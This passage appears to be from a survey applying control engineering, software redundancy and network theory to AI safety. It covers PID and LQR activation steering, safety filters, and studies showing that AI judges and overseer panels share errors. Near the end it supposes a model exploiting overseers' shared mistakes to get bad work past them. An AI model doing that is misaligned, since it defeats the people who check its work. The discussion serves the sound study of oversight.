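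Ordering training data by a simple measure of the text can also help. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compared three curricula, based on the text's length, vocabulary or compressibility, with training on the same data in random order. The ordered versions did better, so at least part of the benefit came from the order. The test favoured curricula somewhat, because the paper tested only ones that had performed especially well early in training.

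Such benefits may shrink as models grow. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three linguistic curricula in the Pythia family of models. All the models went through the same sequence of learning phases. The curricula made the later stages of training more stable in the smaller models, but the difference narrowed in larger ones. A curriculum that helps a small model trained on 100 million words may therefore do little for a large one.

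## Feedback control applied to language models

Control engineers measure what a machine is doing and correct it while it runs, whereas training shapes a language model before anyone uses it. Thermostats and autopilots use this kind of feedback. For many such systems, engineers can prove that the corrections will settle down rather than make things worse. Researchers now apply the same mathematics to language models. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) hope for models that are "as trustworthy and robust as their electromechanical counterparts".

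### How a feedback controller works

A feedback controller compares a measured quantity, such as the temperature of a room, with its desired value, the set point. The difference is the error, which the controller uses to choose its control input, such as the heating power. The most common design, the PID controller, adds three terms:

- The proportional term is the current error times a constant, the gain.
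- The integral term is the running total of past errors times another gain.
- The derivative term is the latest change in the error times a third gain.

Suppose a system's output equals the control input plus a constant disturbance of 1, and the set point is 0. A proportional gain of 4 makes the input −4 times the output. The output then equals 1 − 4 × output, so it is 0.2. A gain of 9 reduces it to 0.1, but no gain reduces it to 0, because at 0 the controller would apply no correction and the disturbance would move the output away from 0 again. Engineers call the remaining error a steady-state error.

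The integral term removes the remaining error. Its running total of the error keeps changing until the error is zero. In the example, adding an integral gain of 1 makes the output shrink by a fifth at each step, from 0.2 to 0.16 to 0.128 and so on. Eventually the integral term supplies the whole −1 that cancels the disturbance.

In systems that respond more slowly, the total built up while the error was large can push the output past the set point. The derivative term reduces this overshoot by lowering the control signal when the error is falling fast.

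How well feedback control works depends on the system. If the correction in the example arrives one step late, each output equals 1 minus 4 times the previous one. Starting from 0, the output goes to 1, −3, 13 and −51. The same gain that removed four-fifths of the disturbance now makes the output swing more widely at each step. A stability proof rules this out only for systems that respond as the proof assumes.

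### Layers as time steps

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, researchers change the model's behaviour by adding a steering vector to these activations as the model runs. To find the vector, they might run the model on prompts that lead to toxic text and on prompts that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

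Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat this as a control problem.

| Feedback control | Steering a language model |
|---|---|
| time step | layer |
| state of the system | activations at that layer |
| set point | average activations for the desired behaviour |
| error | that average minus the average for the undesired behaviour |
| control input | steering vector |

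Popular steering methods set the correction at each layer from the current difference alone, which makes them proportional controllers. One of them, Mean-AcT, can calculate the differences in sequence, so that each takes account of the steering at earlier layers. By the reasoning above, all these methods should leave a steady-state error. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add the other two terms. If *r*(*k*) is the error at layer *k*, their steering vector is

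*u*(*k*) = *K*ₚ*r*(*k*) + *K*ᵢ[*r*(0) + … + *r*(*k* − 1)] + *K*_d[*r*(*k*) − *r*(*k* − 1)]

Proportional, proportional-integral and proportional-integral-derivative steering were compared in a 150-layer model with random weights and in a trained model, Qwen2.5-3B. As control theory predicts, proportional steering left part of the original error in place, adding the integral term removed it after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term made the overshoot smaller.

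### What the stability theorem covers

The theory starts from pairs of prompts, one with the desired property and one without. Let *ē*(*k*) be the average error over all the sampled pairs at layer *k*. Nguyen and colleagues approximate each layer by a linear function, which gives

*ē*(*k* + 1) = *Ā*(*k*)[*ē*(*k*) − *u*(*k*)] + *w*(*k*)

The matrix *Ā* describes how strongly the layer's output responds to a small change in its input, averaged over the pairs. The disturbance *w* contains everything else, including differences between pairs and the curvature that a linear approximation leaves out.

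Their stability theorem covers the proportional and integral terms. Let *M* be the largest size of *Ā* at any layer, and *q* the largest size of *Ā*(1 − *K*ₚ). If *q* + *MK*ᵢ is less than 1, the initial error fades and the remaining error stays within a bound that depends on the disturbance. The integral term also cancels the part of the disturbance that steering can reach. The average error vanishes only if steering can reach all of the disturbance and *Ā* and *w* settle to constant values as the layers go on. By a second theorem, a small enough derivative term preserves this stability.

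The proof contains a sign error, and the condition is not sufficient because it limits only the sizes of the quantities, not their signs. Suppose each layer reverses the error and halves it, so that *Ā* is −0.5. Gains of *K*ₚ = 0.5 and *K*ᵢ = 0.1 easily satisfy the condition, but the integral term now pushes the wrong way, and the error eventually grows by about 4% per layer. A correct theorem must at least also assume that layers do not reverse the error. Nguyen and colleagues did not prove this, but they report observing it, so real models may well satisfy the assumption.

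The theorem also allows only a narrow range of gains. For the model Gemma-2-2B with a proportional gain of 1, the paper gives an upper limit of 0.1355 on the integral gain. This implies that *M* is about 7.4 and that the proportional gain must lie between roughly 0.86 and 1.14. Yet in experiments with a proportional gain of 0, the integral term reduced toxicity in much the same way. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its condition is meant to be sufficient rather than necessary, but it does mean that good test results are weak evidence that the theorem's assumptions hold.

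For safety, the use of an average matters more than any of these details. If steering leaves one prompt 5 units short of the set point and takes another 5 units past it, the average error is zero even though both prompts miss the set point. The theorem also covers only the sampled pairs, but a safe model has to behave well on inputs nobody sampled, including those an attacker has searched for. Finally, the theorem concerns activations, and at present only experiments can show whether a small activation error produces acceptable text.

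### Tests on toxic text

Nguyen and colleagues tested PID steering on two small open models, using 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to write something toxic. A classifier and a language model acting as judge each scored the continuations. The table shows the percentage they marked as toxic, averaged over 10 runs.

| Method | Gemma2-2B, classifier | Gemma2-2B, judge | Llama3-8B, classifier | Llama3-8B, judge |
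|---|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 4.17 | 13.42 | 5.80 | 15.00 |
| ActAdd | 3.96 | 13.43 | 5.57 | 15.73 |
| ITI-C | 0.74 | 5.36 | 1.60 | 6.53 |
| Mean-AcT, in sequence | 0.68 | 3.23 | 1.21 | 5.09 |
| PID steering | 0.51 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 4.36 |

PID steering did best in every column, with little loss of general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell from 53.1 to 51.3% for Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5% for Llama. The paper's headline eightfold reduction in toxicity holds only for the classifier's scores. By the scores of the judge and a second judge, toxicity fell three- to fivefold. The advantage over Mean-AcT is also modest. On Gemma, the classifier's figures were 0.51 ± 0.21 for PID steering and 0.68 ± 0.21 for Mean-AcT, so the ranges overlap.

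After PID steering, the judge still found about six times as much toxic text as the classifier did. No instrument measures toxicity the way a thermostat's thermometer measures temperature, so text steered using one proxy for toxicity may score differently on another.

### Measuring the error while the model runs

PID steering also differs from a thermostat in when it measures the error. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the steering vectors in advance from sample prompts, then apply the same vectors to every user's prompt. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore describes the method as effectively open-loop, meaning control without feedback. The method does not adjust if an unusual prompt produces unusual activations.

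Skifstad and colleagues' own method, A-LQR, measures the activations during each run. At every layer it calculates how strongly the desired feature is present, compares this with a target, and scales the correction to the difference. The form of the correction comes from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classic controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control inputs. They also built S-PID, a PID controller that uses the same live measurements. The table gives the classifier's toxicity percentages from their tests.

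| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50 | 0.72 | 3.64 |
| PID steering | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 |
| S-PID | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| A-LQR | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In this rerun, PID steering had no clear advantage over Mean-AcT, and on Qwen it did not reduce toxicity at all. S-PID, the version with live measurements, reduced toxicity on all three models. This is encouraging for feedback, but S-PID also uses a different target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of measuring. Feedback also isn't essential for reducing toxicity. ActAdd, which doesn't use feedback, reduced toxicity on Qwen to 0.16%, though the model's MMLU score fell from 79% to 61%.

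In a test of truthfulness, A-LQR raised Qwen's combined score for true and informative answers from 53% to 76%, but Qwen's MMLU score fell from 79% to 72%.

Skifstad and colleagues derive a bound on how far the activations can stray from their target. The bound depends on each layer being nearly linear around typical activations. They compared the linear approximations of the same layer for different prompts, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. In Gemma-2-2B, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was only around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on related subjects. They describe the bound as worst-case, but they estimated its constant for each layer's curvature from sampled runs, so the bound could fail for a prompt that takes the model into a region of higher curvature. It held in the ten runs they checked.

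Both methods treat layers as time steps, so their theory covers the production of a single token. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) instead applies feedback from token to token. Its method, CLABS, keeps the steering vector fixed and decides at each token whether to apply it. The probability of steering rises with the current error and with a running average of recent errors, so CLABS steers more in response to a long drift from the desired behaviour than to a brief one.

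The November 2026 results show why the timing matters. Steering about half the tokens to make a model express fear or sadness achieved 89 to 92% of the effect of steering all of them. A separate test of steering against toxicity measured perplexity, which is higher when text looks less natural to a language model. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 23.9 when CLABS steered half the tokens, and 41.2 when every token was steered.

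Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that their controller is stable if steering changes the next token's activations linearly. They call the result a certificate for that linear approximation, "not a worst-case guarantee for the full nonlinear decoding process". The stability condition includes two numbers specific to the model: how far its alignment with the target carries over from one token to the next, and how much a single act of steering changes that alignment. Anyone who moves the controller to another model has to estimate both again.

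The analogy with control theory has suggested new methods for steering language models, and some of them work well. That does not establish that control theory's guarantees hold for these models, and the history of control engineering gives good reason to examine the assumptions behind those guarantees.

### Two guarantees that ended with their assumptions

Engineers regard LQR, the regulator behind A-LQR, highly, partly because it tolerates errors in the model of the system it controls. If the controller can measure the system's whole state, LQR guarantees a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 60 degrees. This means the system stays stable even if its actuator responds with only a little more than half the expected strength, or if the response lags by almost a sixth of a cycle.

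Engineers can rarely measure the whole state. An aircraft's instruments might measure its height but not every force on its wings. The usual solution is a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing quantities by combining noisy measurements with a model of the system. Joining this filter to LQR gives the LQG regulator, which is optimal if the model is right. In the 1970s, engineers still didn't know whether LQG, like LQR, had guaranteed margins. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has none.

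Doyle proved this with a counterexample that has only two state variables. In one version, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is about 6% stronger or 8% weaker than the model assumes. With an extreme assumption about the noise, an excess of less than one part in a million is enough. The controller is still optimal for the system as modeled. Because the method produces a controller so easily, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) advise students to use the time they save to check that it is a good one.

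A language model's developers can read every activation exactly, so A-LQR doesn't need a Kalman filter. But they estimate the quantity they want to control, such as toxicity or honesty, from a direction in the activations, and no theorem limits the error of that estimate. Doyle's result shows that a margin proved for a measured state can disappear when the controller uses an estimate instead, though it does not show that A-LQR is fragile.

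A few years later, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT found a similar problem in adaptive control, where the controller adjusts its own gains as it runs. Theorists had recently proved that several adaptive designs were stable if the designer knew how complex the system was. Rohrs's group simulated a system whose slow behaviour matched a first-order model, which stays stable at any feedback gain. They added fast dynamics that such a model leaves out and that hardly affect the slow behaviour. With these included, any gain above about 17 makes the system unstable.

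A small, persistent disturbance was enough to keep the error from ever reaching zero, so the controller went on adjusting its gain. The gain drifted upwards past the limit, and the output began to oscillate out of control. The proofs were correct, but their assumptions excluded features of the simulated system. Engineers responded with designs that limit the drift, for instance by letting the stored gain slowly leak away. CLABS has a leak of this kind in its running average, so the controller reduces the steady-state error but cannot remove it.

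### Barrier functions and safety filters

Engineers who use neural networks to control physical machines often place a safety filter between the network and the machine so that they don't have to trust the network. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is dangerous. Such a filter can use a barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the machine is safe and reaches zero at the limit of safety. The filter limits how fast this quantity can fall.

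For a robot approaching a wall, the barrier function can be the distance to the wall. Suppose the filter limits the robot's speed to half that distance per second. The robot can then move at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, so it never reaches the wall. This holds however badly the network drives, even in situations absent from its training.

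The guarantee still depends on accurate measurement and an accurate model of the motion. If the sensor reads half a metre too far, the filter lets the robot touch the wall at 0.25 metres per second. If the brakes can slow the robot by only 1 metre per second each second, a robot moving at 5 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop and will hit a wall 10 metres away. A better filter would include the braking distance in the barrier function, but its designer has to know how quickly the brakes can slow the robot.

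The dependence on a model is even plainer in a predictive safety filter, which calculates what the machine will do over the next few moments and accepts an action only if a safe continuation exists. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that such filters already protect some AI systems, but that control methods in general require an explicit mathematical description of the system, which makes a direct transfer to AI difficult. They propose redefining concepts such as stability for systems that learn from data.

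Proofs about learned controllers have similar requirements. For example, *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, a theoretical paper from 2026, shows that a controller computed from a learned, compressed model can stabilise the real system. The proof assumes that the real system is linear and that training covers enough future time steps.

Work on robots also shows how a physical sensor can improve activation steering. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. To make a robot work at a greater height, it sets a target of twice the initial height, measures the height at each step, and adjusts the steering according to the difference. This difference is a physical distance, so measuring it doesn't require guessing at meaning. Constant steering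 often made such robots worse at their tasks because it could not adapt as the situation changed.

Language models can also help control machines without any guarantee about the models themselves. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which a language model slowly adjusts goals and limits, while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable and a safety filter checks every change. The paper treats a slow answer as a delay, a failed request as a lost message, and a hallucination (a plausible but false output) as a disturbance of limited size. It presents the resulting stability argument as a template rather than a theorem, and calls the lack of formal proofs the field's central open problem.

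The assumption about hallucinations is reasonable when the model's output is a number. If the model can only choose a target speed between 0 and 5, it can't be wrong by more than 5. Written advice has no such scale, and changing a single word can make a safe instruction deadly. The table compares what a safety filter needs with what each kind of system provides.

| A safety filter needs | Robot near a wall | Language model writing text |
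|---|---|---|
| a measurable state | distance and speed, from sensors | activations, which developers can read exactly |
| a definition of danger in terms of that state | a distance of zero | none, since harm depends on meaning, on the reader and on later events |
| a model of what happens next | laws of motion | exact for the network's own calculation, but none for users and the outside world |
| a limit on disturbances | for example, the strongest wind | none, since a user can type anything |

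Language models do better than many machines on the first row and partly satisfy the third. They most lack a known connection between the state and the harm. A filter can work where an application supplies one. For example, a payment system can stop an AI agent from spending more than $100 because it can check the amount before any money moves. The limit holds whatever the model does, but the system can't detect whether a $50 payment goes to a fraudster.

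## Redundancy: from hardware to software to AI overseers

When engineers can't guarantee that one part will work, they often install several. An aircraft might have three computers doing the same calculation and a voter that accepts any answer at least two of them give. AI developers use the same measure when they let several models vote on an answer or have one model check another's work. Redundancy protects a system only if the parts fail at different times, which physical parts often do but programs and AI models often don't.

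### Why duplicated parts help

Suppose each of three channels fails once in 1,000 uses and the voter never fails. The system fails only if at least two channels fail together. If their failures are independent, any given pair fails together with probability 0.001 × 0.001. There are three pairs, so the system fails about 3 times in a million uses, which makes it over 300 times as reliable as a single channel.

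Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a power cut. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The shared causes alone make the system fail once in 10,000 uses, about 30 times as often as before. Adding channels hardly helps, because five independent channels would fail as a system about once in 100 million uses, but if a tenth of each channel's failures are shared by all five, the system still fails about once in 10,000.

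Redundancy works well for hardware because parts usually wear out at different times. Eckhardt and colleagues note in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that such failures are generally accepted to be independent, but that the same does not follow for software. Redundant hardware parts can also share a weakness. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Hardware designers therefore look for shared causes of failure and change the design to remove them.

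### Many programs for one task

Three copies of a program contain the same bugs, so a vote among them cannot catch design faults. In the 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues at UCLA proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. Avizienis conjectured that the teams' errors would rarely coincide, and hoped that even lightly tested versions could be combined into reliable software.

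Engineers soon used a two-program version in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg. If the two railway programs disagreed, the signals turned red. But nobody had properly tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to take up to 100 radar echoes, check 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a given circle, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every program.

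Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%.

If *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ are the programs' failure rates and failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on an input is

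*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

Let *P*₁ be the probability that exactly one program fails. The probability that two or more fail together is then 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, which for the measured rates gives about 126 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

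About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does on a computer with limited precision. Three points lie on a line if they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and other students overlooked one of those two cases. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

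### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already provided a model that explains this. Its main idea is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. Two teams that never communicate both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

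average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the prediction from independence. The second is positive whenever θ differs between inputs, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the teams had no contact.

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, that each team has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, and that no team fails on the others. A single program fails once in 10,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in 100 million inputs, but they actually do so once in 100,000. A majority vote among three programs still reduces the failure rate from 100 to 28 in a million. If teams had a 50% chance of failing on the hard input, voting would make no difference, and above 50% it would increase the failure rate. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition under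 which several versions are better than one.

In a later extension of the model, Littlewood and Miller showed that teams using different methods might find different inputs hard. The teams' programs could then fail together even less often than if they failed independently. Keeping teams apart does not produce that kind of difference, so someone has to design it in.

### What the defenders answered

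Avizienis and his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a "casual programming process" on a small problem, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six teams wrote the same program in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. One of the former students, Mark Joseph, added that two programs that give different wrong answers do not cause a voter to accept a wrong answer, because their outputs disagree.

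Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their students' programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because quite different bugs can make two programs fail on the same input. In a NASA experiment, 20 teams at four universities used a method close to UCLA's. The researchers, who included one of the critics, also had to reject independence.

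This settles the question of independence in Knight and Leveson's favour, at least for the programs studied. But Joseph's objection is stronger than they acknowledged. They replied that a system that produces no answer has failed, which is true of an aircraft that has to keep flying. A train, however, can stop at a red signal, so a disagreement between its programs is useful even when both are wrong.

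The method also reduces failures considerably even when the programs do not fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 700 to 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million. In the NASA experiment, the rate fell from 6,000 to 200 in a million.

The lack of independence matters most where the required failure rate is too low to measure. American regulators expect a critical system in an airliner to fail at most about once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Nobody can test a program for that long. Multiplying the higher failure rates measured for individual versions would give a valid estimate only if the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software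 Reliability* that no experiment can justify that assumption at such low rates.

### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed screening.

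| Results on a million inputs | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| the same, if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| average failures of three programs with a vote | about 40 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs on average but gained less from voting. Many of them made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. Changing the coding system or the language did not prevent this. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different coding systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

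Ron and colleagues regard the drop in average failures from 387 to 131 as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. However, one program produced 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for three. Voting easily overrules one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the programs make.

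### Shared mistakes among AI models

When AI models vote or check one another's answers, they take the place of the separately written programs, and they could fail together for several reasons. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that different companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. Separately trained models may also develop similar internal features.

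Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on another set, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

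Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But for voting, it doesn't matter why models choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. The judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked an error as correct whenever they shared it.

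Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both are right on 64% of the questions and make the same mistake on 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

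Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. In a second experiment, nine models judged other models' written answers, and all nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after correction for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another family as 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

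The trend continued in 2026. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared the errors of several panels. They converted the average correlation ρ between the errors of *n* judges into an effective number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This number measures how much information the votes contain and does not predict the majority's accuracy. The table gives their results for 400 pairs of responses.

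| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet any two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. That does not make them a worse panel than the small models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula needed to compare them. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, both are wrong with probability

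*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Based on the averages in the table, two small models are both wrong about 16% of the time, and two leading models about 5%. But when one small model is wrong, a second is also wrong in 47% of cases, compared with 60% for the leading models. Two better models are therefore both wrong less often, but the second is less likely to catch the first one's mistakes, which is a problem for any developer who relies on it as a separate safeguard.

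It isn't clear why capable models share more of their errors. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing removes one-off faults and leaves those caused by difficulties in the problem itself, and training could have the same effect. Two findings count against this as a full explanation. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between leading models hardly changed after correcting for how hard small models found each item.

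### What a panel of models is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models from seven families. Each judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

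Many of these questions are ambiguous, which may explain some of the shared errors. But on a different task with clearer answers, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges. Panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8, although that estimate assumes people's errors on a given question are independent, which biases it in their favour.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that were wrong usually picked the same wrong option, so voting could not correct the error. Neither voting nor choosing among models can help when all of them fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that, in open-ended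 mathematics and coding, this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models imply.

Choosing models from different families does little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models, using simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from the same family.

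Measured differences between models are a better guide. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, small and leading models shared few errors. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote on the 400 pairs above from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, at 93.3%. On a second data set, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best.

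Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers, which an overseer often doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is true. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right.

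These studies mostly measure ordinary mistakes on questions with known answers. An attacker, or a model trying to get bad work past its overseers, could look for mistakes the overseers share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that tricks that fool one model can also fool others, so a single trick may work on every member of a panel. A different kind of safeguard, such as a spending limit enforced by ordinary code, doesn't share that weakness.

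### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Shared errors can also do harm when the models' outputs are never put to a vote. A field of identical plants, a monoculture, may grow well for years until a disease that can kill one plant kills them all. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many firms use one algorithm, their decisions can get worse even without a shock like this, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaced.

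In a simplified example, two firms choose in random order, each hiring one applicant from a pool of three. One applicant is outstanding. An algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 10% and last 20%. Each firm's own recruiters rank her first only 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%, but the two firms' recruiters judge her independently.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so one of them hires her 80% of the time. If both use their recruiters, the first firm hires her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiters compare her with the one applicant left and prefer her 65% of the time. Her total chance is 50% + 50% × 65%, or 82.5%. Yet each firm has a better chance of hiring her with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and her total chance falls from 82.5% to 80% because neither firm makes a separate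 assessment that could correct the algorithm when it ranks her last.

The farmer can guard against disease by keeping some variety. In the hiring example, variety is useful every day, but no single firm has a reason to provide it. AI developers could face the same problem if each adopts the most accurate overseer available.

The size of the loss from monoculture depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one theoretical model of hiring and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk in that setting. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Firms that all used the same model were less likely to hire the best applicants, as the theory predicts. But firms did best with the latest model from each of five companies, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the disadvantage of having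 more correlated errors than models picked at random.

Every firm can reject the same applicant even when the firms use different models. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen model, and about 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3%, though some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job.

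## Network structure: from food webs to banks and the Internet

Systems that share a weakness can all fail at once, and even those with different weaknesses can fail one after another if they depend on each other. The pattern of their connections then determines how far the damage spreads. Researchers draw such patterns as networks whose nodes might be species, banks or computers. Drawn this way, systems from very different fields look alike. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, this resemblance helped bring advice about stability from ecology and epidemiology into banking.

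### May's criterion

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, showed that randomly connected ecosystems become less stable as they gain species and links between them. Ecologists had believed that ecosystems with more of both were more stable. *The stability–complexity relationship at age 40* (Allesina and Tang, 2015) derives May's result with newer mathematics.

Suppose that *S* species live in equilibrium until something slightly changes their numbers. If *x*ᵢ is the deviation of species *i* from its usual number, then for small deviations

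d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*x*ᵢ + *M*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *M*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + …

The term −*x*ᵢ means that each species would recover if the others stayed at their usual numbers. *M*ᵢⱼ is the effect of species *j* on species *i*. May drew these effects at random instead of measuring them. Each effect is nonzero with probability *C*, called the connectance, and the nonzero effects come from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

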